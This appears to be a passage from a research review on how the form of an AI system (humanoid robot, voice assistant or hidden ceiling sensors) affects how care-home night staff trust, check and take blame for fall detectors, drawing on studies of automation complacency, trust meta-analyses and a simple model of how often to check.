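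The idea of a crumple zone can also lead people to excuse too much, because a person who takes blame that belongs to a company can still have neglected their own job. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety culture and found that the software had failed to classify Herzberg correctly. They also found Vasquez had been looking at a phone.

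Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar imbalance in everyday work. People relied on artificial partners about as much as on human ones (g = −0.02) but held the artificial partners less responsible. The researchers warn that the human partner may therefore bear too much of the accountability. This warning is tentative because most of the evidence on responsibility comes from imagined encounters.

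Form probably affects who ends up in the crumple zone. After a missed fall, a family who saw the humanoid robot in the corridor can at least ask whether it failed. If the home uses ceiling sensors that the family has never heard of, the night worker is the only suspect they can see. This is an inference from how people explain errors by systems they don't know about. Knowing about the automation does not protect people from blame, since the operators at Three Mile Island and the driver in Tempe knew they were working with it and were still blamed.

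### Feeling responsible

Overseers themselves may feel less responsible when a machine seems to have a mind. None of the experiments here varied how much of a mind a machine seemed to have and then counted the errors its overseers caught, so any effect on oversight has to be inferred from separate findings.

Social loafing is the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. In a 1913 experiment, men pulled on a rope, and the larger the group, the further its pull fell short of the sum of their individual pulls. A common explanation is that responsibility spreads across the group. Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, looked for the same effect in 102 people who solved a work task online with a text-based assistant. They found signs of loafing, and participants tended to hand responsibility to the assistant.

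This supports the idea that people treat software as a teammate who can do some of the work. But the experiment used only one form of AI, so it can't show that the assistant's conversational manner caused the effect. A silent tool that did half the work might have had the same effect. A 2023 experiment on circuit-board inspection tested whether people loaf when working beside an industrial robot that doesn't converse.

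The newest evidence, from October 2026, suggests that the feeling of responsibility fades for a reason unrelated to the machine's mind. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) ran two online experiments on what people feel when a computer carries out their instruction. They used intentional binding, the tendency to underestimate the delay between a deliberate action and its effect. A short estimate therefore indicates a feeling of having caused the effect, which people may be unable to report.

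In the second experiment, which had 47 people in the analysis, participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a cartoon ghost moved that way to win or lose ten points. In some rounds they chose the direction, and in others the computer picked at random. Participants underestimated the delay between the key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds, after an adjustment for the length of the delay. They did not significantly underestimate the delay between the voice and the ghost's movement. People seemed to feel that they had caused the computer's reply but not the outcome.

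Choosing the direction did not change these estimates, but it made a big difference to participants' answers when the researchers asked how far they had caused the movement. Participants mostly said they had caused it when they had picked the direction and won points, and mostly said they hadn't when the computer had picked. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers can't count on users to feel responsible instinctively, and should build in "friction" that makes them stop and think about their responsibility.

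The adjusted figures are deviations from a line that the researchers fitted to everyone's estimates. These deviations average out to zero, so if estimates of one delay fall below the line, estimates of the other will tend to fall above it. The result shows that people felt less agency over the outcome than over the computer's reply, but it is weaker evidence that they felt none over the outcome. The researchers also acknowledge that the stakes were trivial.

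Didion and colleagues modelled their work on an experiment by Pfister and colleagues in which one person's action prompted another person to act. In both studies, people felt little agency over the final outcome, so delegating seems to weaken the sense of agency whether the helper is a person or a program. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that people felt about as much control with artificial partners as with human ones (g = 0.01, from nine studies). People ascribed less agency to the machines, so if ascribing more agency to a partner reduced their own sense of control, they should have felt more in control with machines than with people.

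The form of an interface may still matter for other reasons. Didion and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people felt less agency when they gave a command by voice than when they pressed a button. Heavy computer assistance also reduced people's sense of agency, even when it helped them reach their goal. A night worker who tells the bedside assistant to cancel an alert might therefore feel less responsible than one who presses a button on her pager, even if she sees both devices as mere gadgets.

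There is better evidence that people check more when they have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or recommended the wrong action. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer mistakes when the aid failed than students who weren't accountable. In a 1998 study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that those who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The pilot result is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable, but the student study was an experiment. Accountability made a difference in that experiment even though the aid had no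 face or voice.

A care home could apply this to all three of its fall detectors by reviewing a sample of the night staff's decisions with them, including decisions from nights without an alert. The review would have to consider what staff could have known and done, because holding a worker accountable for falls she had no way to detect would put her in the crumple zone, where she takes the blame for the machine's failure.

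## How trust differs between robots, chatbots and embedded systems

The form of an AI system could affect oversight by changing how much people trust it. Care workers who have to answer for missed falls have a reason to check a fall detector, but they may see little point in checking one they trust. Researchers have measured attitudes to robots, chatbots and algorithms in hundreds of studies, but they have much less often measured how people with those attitudes act.

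### How trust changes with experience

Glikson and Woolley's 2020 review found that people usually start with little trust in a robot and trust it more as they work with it, while their trust in virtual and embedded AI tends to start high and fall once the system makes errors. This pattern concerns cognitive trust, a person's judgement of how competent and dependable a system is. Emotional trust, which rests on feelings such as liking, depended more on human-like design.

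Expectations may explain much of the difference. A new care worker has probably never worked beside a humanoid robot, so she doesn't trust it until she has seen it manage basic tasks, such as getting through a doorway. She has used software for years, though, and may assume that a sensor alert on her pager is right. Her trust in the robot grows with each uneventful patrol, but she trusts the sensors less after their first false alarm.

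If trust does develop in this way, a survey's result can depend on when it is taken. In an invented example, staff rate their trust on a seven-point scale. In the first week they give the robot 3 and the ceiling sensors 6, and three months later they give the robot 5 and the sensors 4. Neither set of ratings would show which system staff oversee better, because the drop in the sensors' score may simply mean that staff have learned how often the sensors are wrong.

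Trust in embedded AI can only drop in this way if people find out about the errors. In an experiment, researchers can show participants the right answer. Nobody tells the night worker which falls the sensors missed, so her trust could stay high for months.

Glikson and Woolley's review also includes exceptions. Some people obeyed a robot in an apparent emergency even though it had already shown faults, which is hard to explain if initial trust is low. People can also be wary of an algorithm from the start if the task seems to need human judgement, such as hiring. Glikson and Woolley warn that the studies measured trust in many different ways and relied heavily on short experiments with small samples. They expected trust to develop differently over longer periods and with higher stakes, both of which apply to a care home at night.

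### What a human-like design adds to a robot

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) pooled 78 studies of robots with more or less human-like designs. Human-like design raised reported trust by 0.73 standard deviations (d = 0.73, confidence interval 0.22 to 1.24). The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings vary. If it is 1.2 points on a seven-point trust scale, the increase is nearly 0.9 points.

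A d of 0.73 also means that a person rating a human-like robot would give a higher rating than a person rating a mechanical-looking one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if design made no difference. On this scale, the confidence interval runs from 56% to 81%, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

Human-like design had no consistent effect on how well people performed the task or how safe they thought the robot was. Care home staff may therefore trust a robot more if it has a face, without doing their work any better. The extra trust is a mistake if they already trusted the robot as much as it deserved, but it could help if they had trusted it too little. The meta-analysis covers only robots, so it can't show whether people trust a robot more than a chatbot or a ceiling sensor.

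### Machines compared with human staff

*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing all three forms. The meta-analysis covers 943 effects from 327 studies with about 282,000 respondents. Each study compared a machine with a human employee in a job such as serving coffee, answering questions or recommending products. The researchers analysed robots, chatbots and algorithms separately, using "algorithms" to mean programs that turn an input into an output without holding a conversation.

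Algorithms are the closest match to embedded AI in these data, but an imperfect one, because participants had to know about the algorithm to compare it with a human adviser. The comparison between forms is also indirect, because each study compared its machine with a human doing the same job, and the robots and algorithms often did different jobs.

The effects are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means people responded less favourably to the machine than to the human. Gelbrich and colleagues treat a machine as equivalent to a human if the correlation is −0.1 or higher.

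| Response | Robots | Chatbots | Algorithms | Reliable differences between forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | −0.167 | −0.122 | −0.105 | Robots below algorithms |
| Seeming human | −0.639 | −0.147 (not significant) | −0.373 | Robots lowest, chatbots highest |
| Warmth | −0.382 | −0.054 (not significant) | −0.169 | Robots below both others |
| Competence | −0.199 | −0.132 | −0.087 (not significant) | None |
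| Opinions of the agent, including trust | −0.205 | −0.237 | −0.152 | None |

Robots did worst overall, though not significantly worse than chatbots. Their overall correlation of −0.167 corresponds to a d of about −0.34, a modest disadvantage that comes mainly from how human and how warm the robots seemed. In the category of opinions that includes trust, chatbots scored lowest, but the three forms did not differ reliably. Only 20 of the effects in that category involved robots, so the analysis could have missed a modest difference.

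People found robots the least human, even though robots have bodies. Gelbrich and colleagues suggest that a body makes it obvious that a robot is a machine. But a chatbot's messages can look much like those typed by an employee.

Customers' behaviour towards machines and human staff differed much less than their opinions of them. The three correlations for behaviour lay between −0.014 and −0.038, and none differed reliably from zero. Customers seemed to have reservations about the machines, but they chose them, or bought from the firms that used them, about as often as with human staff.

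This finding is less secure for robots and chatbots than for algorithms. Only 92 of the 943 effects concern behaviour, and 68 of those come from algorithms, 16 from robots and eight from chatbots. The margins of error also allow a small difference. For behaviour towards the agent itself, such as choosing it, the 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.07, which only just excludes the overall disadvantage of machines across all responses (−0.127).

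### Names, faces and bad news

A more human-like appearance narrowed the gap between robots and human staff but widened the gap between chatbots and human staff. Responses to chatbots were worst a little above the middle of a nine-point scale of human likeness. Gelbrich and colleagues think cartoonish or stylised figures distract people from the conversation, and they recommend a simple icon.

Both robots and chatbots scored better when they had names. In the researchers' model, robots scored −0.229 relative to a human without a name and −0.017 with one, while named chatbots scored −0.010. These figures come from comparing different studies, so the named robots may have differed from the others in ways the model did not capture. But if even part of the effect is real, a care home could make its robot noticeably more welcome by naming it, without improving the robot's ability to detect a fall.

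The gap between machines and humans also shrank in all three forms when the outcome was bad for the customer. Gelbrich and colleagues explain that people take a refusal, such as a rejected loan application, less personally from a machine. This need not contradict the evidence that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm after an error, because a rejection is bad news for the applicant even when it is correct, and customers may also react badly to a human who lets them down. Someone who takes a refusal calmly may be less likely to ask whether it was a mistake, although the meta-analysis did not test this.

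Gelbrich and colleagues selected studies of customers, who have no duty to catch errors. They left out studies in which a machine supported an employee instead of replacing one, though overseers are usually employees with that kind of support. About 70% of the studies used imagined scenarios. A night worker who gets a fall detector's alert therefore has little in common with most of the people in the data.

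The data also end in June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so they can include little work on fluent chatbots. Newer studies in the set showed a smaller gap between humans and both chatbots and algorithms. The robot studies showed no such trend, but they began only in 2016.

*Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026), an update from July 2026, adds later studies and analyses 1,191 effects, including correlations between people's different responses. It finds signs that people can see a machine as warm or competent even if it doesn't seem human. If so, a voice assistant or a plain pager alert could seem as competent as a robot with a face.

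Miederer and colleagues' findings on risk are more worrying for oversight. People mostly saw machines as less of a disadvantage when a task carried a risk of poor performance, as financial advice does. The researchers had predicted this because machines can deliver stable and correct results. Care workers might assume the same of a fall detector, so the risk involved would not necessarily make them more watchful.

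### Human likeness without a body

A Chinese meta-analysis, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025), pooled 62 studies with 18,878 participants. It found a moderate positive correlation between trust and human likeness in appearance, movement, personality and voice taken together. The correlation was stronger for agents without physical bodies than for robots. The paper reports this difference for appearance, movement and personality, but not for voice. These results seem at first to contradict the finding that human-like looks harm trust in chatbots.

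The link between human-like features and trust can be stronger for one form of AI even when people trust another form more. Suppose that these features raise average trust in a chatbot from 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and in a robot from 5 to 6. They raise trust in the chatbot by twice as much, yet people still trust the robot more. A designer could use the strength of the link to decide where human-like features will have the most effect, but a manager can't use it to tell which form staff will trust too much.

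The two meta-analyses also address different questions. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao examined whether people trust a machine more when it is more humanlike, while Gelbrich and colleagues examined whether human likeness brings responses to a machine closer to those to a human employee. Adding a face to a chatbot could therefore increase trust somewhat even if the chatbot still compares badly with a person. Gelbrich and colleagues also combined trust with many other responses.

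Gelbrich and colleagues raise another problem with earlier meta-analyses, many of which used customers' impressions of how human a machine seemed instead of rating its design. A person who likes a chatbot may call it both human-like and trustworthy, and the resulting correlation would be weak evidence of how adding a face affects trust.

In the Chinese analysis, trust was also linked more strongly to human-like voices in organisational workplaces, and to appearance and personality elsewhere. This suggests that the bedside assistant's voice may matter more than its looks to the night staff who work with it. Residents are at home, so they may respond more to its looks and manner.

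### One language model in two forms

The same language model can be put into different forms. In *Botson*, Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They built a small, seven-motor humanoid robot that waved, danced or looked sad depending on the emotion the model chose for each reply. Six people worked on a five-by-five crossword with help from the robot and from a voice-only version of ChatGPT running the same model. Three started with the robot and three with the voice-only version, and they spent about five minutes with each.

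Participants rated the voice-only version more helpful than the robot (4.33 against 2.83 out of 5). On average, they had no preference when asked which they trusted more to give correct or useful answers, scoring 3.00 on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the voice) to 5 (strongly prefer the robot). Half of them found the robot more fun.

With six people, the neutral average on trust can't establish that form makes no difference, and it could hide strong preferences in opposite directions. Besides its body, the robot had a deliberately mechanical voice and a button that people had to press to start talking, and the researchers had told the model to keep the robot's replies to about 30 words. Participants said that the conversation with ChatGPT flowed better, and this, rather than the robot's body, may explain the helpfulness scores. Abu-raddaha and colleagues plan to fix the voice and the button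 before running a larger study.

A second pilot varied the robot's manner but not its body. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people at Laurentian University in Canada solve a mystery with a small mobile robot in November and December 2025. One version answered questions and otherwise said little, while the other offered encouragement and help when it inferred that a person was frustrated or stuck. Participants who worked with the second version reported more trust afterwards, but their overall task accuracy was not reliably different.

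The two tasks in the mystery gave people different reasons to trust the robot. In the first, they had to pick one suspect out of 24 by asking yes-or-no questions, and the robot knew the answers. In the second, they had ten minutes to find a missing robot from technical logs. The robot helping them could not see the logs and could give only general advice from its language model, so anyone who trusted it equally on both tasks would have trusted it too much or too little on at least one. Participants completed a single 21-item trust questionnaire at the end, which can't show whether their trust differed between the tasks.

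Heron and Lau describe the sample as modest, and because of dropouts, they could not assign everyone to a version at random. The extra trust also weakened when the robot and the participant had trouble understanding each other. Still, the pilot has an advantage over many earlier robot experiments, in which a hidden human operator ran the machine. Participants in those experiments rarely experienced the misheard words and slow replies of a working robot, so their trust may be weak evidence of how much people trust robots in use.

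### From trust scores to checking

Reported trust rose in the robot studies without a consistent gain in performance, and customers bought from machines they had reservations about. In both cases people's attitudes poorly predicted the outcome, but neither performance nor purchasing measures whether people check a system's output. Relying on a system is also different from checking it. For example, a night worker might open the video clip for every alert, find that every alert is right, and act on them all. She relies fully on the detector and also checks it fully. A colleague who cancels every alert without looking neither relies on the detector nor checks it.

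There are still reasons to expect some connection. People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent were more likely to switch to its advice in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, and it would be strange if trust had no influence on whether someone looks twice. But even a large effect on trust can turn into a small effect on checking. If human-like design affects checking only through trust, a rough estimate is:

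change in checking = change in trust × correlation between trust and checking

Changes in trust and checking are both measured in standard deviations. With a hypothetical correlation of −0.3, meaning that people who trust more tend to check somewhat less, the 0.73 increase in trust in human-like robots would reduce checking by about 0.22 standard deviations. If staff check 60% of alerts on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, they would then check about 56%. Across the confidence interval for trust, the drop would be between about one and seven percentage points.

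The real correlation may be stronger or weaker, and it may vary between forms. A worker can check a robot's report by looking at the resident beside it, but to check ceiling sensors on a night with no alerts, she has to walk the whole corridor. Two people with the same trust score could easily behave differently because checking the sensors takes more effort. The estimate also leaves out any effect a design might have on checking without changing trust, for example by drawing attention to a robot's face.

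Trust scores may not be comparable across forms. Someone who gives a humanoid robot 5 out of 7 may be thinking partly about whether it will bump into her, while a 5 for home sensors may refer only to whether they detect falls. Given current research, a higher trust score is weak evidence that people will check the same system less, and even weaker evidence of which of two forms they will check less.

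A care home that wants to know how much staff check the system would do better to count how often they open the clip before cancelling an alert, and how often they visit a room when there has been no alert. It could then compare those counts across the three builds, with the same residents and similar shifts. The count of room visits matters more for missed falls, which produce no alert.

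## Why people stop checking reliable automation

A fall detector that has worked for six months gives night staff little reason to look in on a quiet room. If it then develops a fault, hours may pass before anyone notices. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, and missing failures as a result. Researchers have studied it for decades, mostly with gauges and decision aids on a screen. Those systems had no face or body, so the experiments show how far checking can decline for reasons unrelated to a machine's form.

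Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may be. Designers automate normal operation and expect a person to take over when conditions become abnormal. The operator then has little to do for long periods, but must act well on the rare occasions when something goes wrong.

### Missed failures in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to detect. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed the same for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched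 between high and low every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that participants who watched for malfunctions without automation caught more than 70% of them, but the detection rate was well below that when automation did the watching and participants had two other tasks to do.

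In a second experiment, monitoring the system was the participants' only task, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them only when they were busy with something else.

Changing the pattern of reliability and the number of tasks was enough to make people miss failures, even though the screen looked much the same throughout. This supports reliability and workload, two of the rival explanations for poor oversight. If a care home found that people supervised its ceiling sensors less well than its robot, it would have to rule out both explanations before attributing the difference to the sensors' invisibility.

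Reliability is only part of the explanation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. But even with the least reliable automation, they caught fewer than people who did the whole job by hand. Having any automation at all seems to have reduced their vigilance.

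### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute these results to limited attention. Someone with several tasks can't watch everything, and according to their review, operators tend to favour the tasks they do by hand over the automated one. For example, a night worker who is helping one resident to the bathroom when another rings for a drink may not check the fall detection system, because fall detection is the only one of her jobs that seems to be taken care of.

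The same account covers automation bias, which means accepting an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the worker does nothing about a fall because her pager is silent. In a commission error, she calls an ambulance for a dropped duvet because her pager reports a fall. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because in both, people pay too little attention to evidence that could show the machine is wrong.

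Their review found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. This bias appeared in teams too, so a second care worker on the shift may not catch what the first one misses.

Eye-tracking studies fit this account. Merritt and colleagues report that people who missed automation failures had spent less time looking at the part of the screen that showed what the automation was doing. Two research teams moved that display to the centre of the screen, but complacency persisted. This suggests that making a system easy to see is not enough to make people monitor it properly. However, a robot in a corridor may attract more attention than a gauge on a screen, and these studies did not test robots.

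People's minds can also wander. Gouraud and colleagues connect complacency with mind wandering, which studies estimate takes up 24% to 60% of people's time. In one experiment they describe, pilots flew approaches in a simulator while researchers asked at intervals what they were thinking about. When more of the flying was automated and they didn't need to interact with the automation, the pilots thought more about unrelated matters, although they could have used the time to plan the rest of the flight.

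This seems to conflict with the 1993 finding that people monitor well when they have no other task. The difference may lie in how long people watch and how often anything happens. Participants in the 1993 study worked in half-hour sessions and encountered repeated failures, while a night shift in a care home lasts for hours and may pass without a fall. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. Care home staff could therefore monitor poorly both when they are too busy and when they have too little to do. It is also unclear whether mind wandering causes complacency or results from it.

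Research on partly automated cars is similarly mixed. In their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. Some studies found unsuitable levels of mental workload under automation, while others found levels similar to manual driving.

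Learned habits of responding may be enough to explain why people stop checking reliable automation, even if they feel none of the smugness that the word "complacency" suggests. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulated an operator as a network of simple units, which has no opinion of the automation. The simulation still reproduced the basic complacency effect and the benefit of varying reliability.

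Attitudes could still explain why some people check more than others. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would monitor various automated systems in imagined situations with a heavy workload. People's attitudes to monitoring were moderately correlated with their answers (0.42 in absolute value), and adding these attitudes to measures of how readily people trust machines improved the prediction. An employer who wants to know who will check a system may therefore learn more by asking about attitudes to checking than about trust. But the study measured intentions, which busy people may not carry out.

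### How much the automation does

A failure is also harder to handle when the automation has been doing more of the work. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), based on a meta-analysis that members of the team published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments comparing lower and higher degrees of automation (DOA).

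The 2014 analysis divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the first stage, a fall detector might only show the camera picture from a room where something has moved. At the second, it would report a probable fall. At the third, it would recommend calling an ambulance, and at the fourth, it would call one itself. A system counted as more automated if it covered later stages or did more within a stage.

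The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings matched. Tau runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every step up in automation came with better performance. While the automation worked, more of it generally meant better performance (0.51). When it broke down and people had to take over, more automation meant worse performance (−0.34). People also tended to know less about what was happening (−0.29).

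The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only analyse information with ones that also choose an action. The figures were 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure is less certain because not all six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Still, it suggests that a care home should be more cautious about a detector that decides what to do than about one that reports a probable fall and leaves the decision to staff.

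Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. A computerised assistant helped the crews run test procedures, with three degrees of automation and a manual version for comparison. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did no worse, and they understood the situation better on the researchers' measure.

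Wickens and colleagues object that the valve was part of the plant, and that the assistant itself kept working. Similarly, testing how care-home staff respond to a fall when the detector is working doesn't show what they would do if it failed. Wickens and colleagues also point out that each condition had only eight crews, and that the operators reported feeling more out of touch with higher degrees of automation. These are good reasons not to treat the study as a refutation. But Wickens and colleagues concede that it is still unclear how far the lumberjack effect applies to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning have broader doubts about using experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

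None of these studies compared forms, but they point to a likely source of error in studies that do. Embedded systems often act without asking anyone, while a robot or voice assistant may ask first. If staff handle the embedded system's failures worse, the cause could be its greater autonomy rather than its form. A fair comparison would give all three fall detectors the same authority to act without asking.

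### When rare checking makes sense

Someone who misses a failure may still have checked often enough. Checking takes time away from other work. Care home staff who visited every room every five minutes, for example, would have no time for anything else and would wake the residents. If a system hardly ever fails, a sensible person will check it rarely and will sometimes be elsewhere when it does fail.

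In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected that the term "complacency" blames the operator when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Their objection, quoted in *Complacency*, an article from the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, resembles Elish's argument about moral crumple zones.

Merritt and colleagues describe two ways to decide who is complacent. Some researchers infer complacency only when an operator has missed an error. This is somewhat circular, because missed errors are also what complacency is supposed to explain. It also depends on luck, since two people may check equally often and only one of them miss an error. Other researchers compare a person's rate of checking to the best possible rate, which requires a way to calculate the best rate.

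### How often to check

A simple inspection model supplies one. Suppose that the fall detector sometimes develops a fault, such as a sensor slipping out of position, and then misses every fall in that room until somebody checks it. Each check costs c, faults occur at a rate of λ per hour, and an undetected fault costs L per hour. If staff check every T hours, they pay c/T per hour for checking. A fault can occur at any time between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 hours before someone finds it. When λT is small, the total cost per hour is about:

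cost per hour = c/T + λLT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c/λL)

For example, suppose the loss is 0.5 units per check and 4 units for each hour a fault goes undetected, with one fault every 100 hours on average (λ = 0.01). The best interval between checks is then √(1/0.04), or 5 hours. At that interval, checks and undetected faults each account for a loss of 0.10 units per hour, for a total of 0.20. The table compares this case with three others, which also use invented numbers.

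| Situation | Hours between checks | Cost of checks per hour | Cost of undetected faults per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct belief about faults | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Staff think faults are 25 times rarer | 25 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Staff think faults are 25 times more common | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Each check costs four times as much | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

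Staff who check every 5 hours are not complacent, even though an average fault goes unnoticed for two and a half hours. Staff who think faults are 25 times rarer than they are will check every 25 hours. They expect an average loss of 0.04 units per hour, but the actual loss is about 0.52 (or about 0.48 by an exact calculation, since the approximation is a little rough for such a long interval). Their choice is sensible given what they believe, so telling them the true fault rate may achieve more than urging them to try harder.

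Checking too often can be just as wasteful. A nervous manager who orders hourly checks also incurs costs of 0.52 units per hour, almost all of it in staff time. If faults really were 25 times rarer, the correct interval would be 25 hours, and the cost would fall to 0.04 units per hour. A very reliable system can therefore be safer and cheaper overall even though people check it less. Readers can easily overlook this when studies report only how many failures people missed.

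The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that every check finds the fault, that the fault rate stays constant, and that checking is the same burden whether the worker is busy or idle. The last assumption matters most for the 1993 experiment, in which people monitored well until they had other tasks. Other tasks make checking more burdensome because people must neglect them to look at the automation. Some of what looks like complacency may therefore be a reasonable response to having too much to do.

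Other standards can lead to different conclusions. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. That strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability, whereas under the inspection formula, the best number of checks falls as faults become rarer. The paper then applied its model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

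### Why hidden systems might get fewer checks

The formula suggests two ways in which a hidden form could weaken monitoring. Both are predictions, and none of the experiments above tested them.

One reason staff may check a hidden system less often is that each check may take more work, as when a night worker has to walk the whole corridor to check the ceiling sensors. The best interval between checks is proportional to the square root of the work each check takes, so a check that takes four times as much work doubles the interval from 5 hours to 10. An average fault then goes unnoticed for 5 hours instead of two and a half. Staff would be checking less for good reason, and the home could fix the problem by making checks easier, perhaps with a test button or a daily status message.

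The other prediction is that people will underestimate how often a hidden system fails. Staff can hear the robot hit a door frame, but a sensor blocked by a curtain for an hour may start working again before anyone checks it. If the sensor missed a fall during that hour, staff may explain it away, as many Facebook users explained away missing posts.

Suppose that staff learn about only a fraction q of the faults and take those to be all of them. They will then believe that the fault rate is qλ, and the interval they choose will be:

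T = T*/√q

If staff learn about only one fault in four, they will check every 10 hours instead of every 5. If they learn about one in 25, they will check every 25 hours, as in the table. If each check also costs four times as much, they will wait 50 hours, because the two effects multiply. People who check less often also find fewer of the short-lived faults, so the system seems even more reliable and they may check even less.

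Even people who notice every fault can overestimate a system's reliability if no faults occur early on. A system that has one fault every 100 hours on average has about a 37% chance of running for its first 100 hours without one. Aerossurance describes a similar mistake by railway workers near Doncaster in 2015. They had walked from their work site without trouble earlier that day, assumed they could walk back, and had a near miss because trains were still running.

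The 1993 experiment only partly supports the second prediction. People whose automation regularly went through unreliable periods kept catching its failures, perhaps because those periods reminded them that it could fail. But people whose automation was constantly unreliable did worse, even though they also had many failures to learn from. They may have missed so many that they never realised how unreliable the automation was. Alternatively, people may respond more to a change in reliability than to its level, which the formula doesn't allow for.

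Neither prediction depends on invisibility itself. A sensor system that sends staff a daily report of its own faults could be easier to check than a robot at the far end of the building. The robot's most serious errors may also go unnoticed, because neither system raises an alert when it fails to detect a fall. Staff might even overestimate the robot's fall detection because it gets through doorways so well.

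A controlled test of the three fall detectors could separate these explanations if it also varied how much effort a check takes and how many past failures staff hear about. If staff still checked some detectors more often than others when effort and feedback were equal, that would suggest appearance itself affects checking. If the difference disappeared, a care home could keep its sensors in the ceiling and concentrate on test buttons and fault reports.

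### Training people with failures

Exposing trainees to automation failures is one of the better-supported remedies for complacency. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the aid make rare wrong diagnoses during training. They later looked up more of the available information before accepting the aid's advice than the others did, but the training did not eliminate complacency.

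Training in the 2008 experiment reduced insufficient checking but didn't eliminate it, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used this kind of training, so it is unclear how much it would reduce the lumberjack effect.

Seeing failures corrects a belief that they hardly ever happen. But trainers have to fit many failures into a short course, and trainees may conclude the system fails all the time. Under the formula, if they believed faults were 25 times more common than they are, they would check every hour, for a loss of 0.52 units, which is as bad as checking every 25 hours. Trainers could reduce this risk by telling people the real failure rate along with the examples. The extra checking may also fade once staff have worked with the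 system for months without seeing another failure.

Other laboratory results suggest changes to the work itself. Varying the automation's reliability improved monitoring in the 1993 study, but a care home should not deliberately make its fall detector less reliable. Occasionally returning control to the operator is more practical, and the connectionist model reproduced the benefit. Staff could do some night rounds as if they had no detector, while leaving it on to protect the residents. They could then compare what they found with the detector's log to identify some of the failures they would otherwise miss.

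Merritt and colleagues also report that complacency is more likely with a highly reliable aid when nobody explains its behaviour. A short reason on the pager, such as "person on floor for 20 seconds", would give staff something to compare with the video clip. It would not help with falls that the sensors miss, since no message arrives. To test for missed falls, the home could leave a weighted dummy on the floor of an empty room at irregular times and record whether the detector raises the alarm.

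## How faces, bodies and fluent speech change what people check

A gauge shows people little except its reading. A robot may also have a face, which people look at even when it conveys no information, and a chatbot's answer can be fluent but false. A face or fluent writing could change how people check a machine, even if its reliability and their workload stay the same. To study this, researchers have recorded where people look, how long they spend, how much they inspect, which sources they open and how many errors they find.

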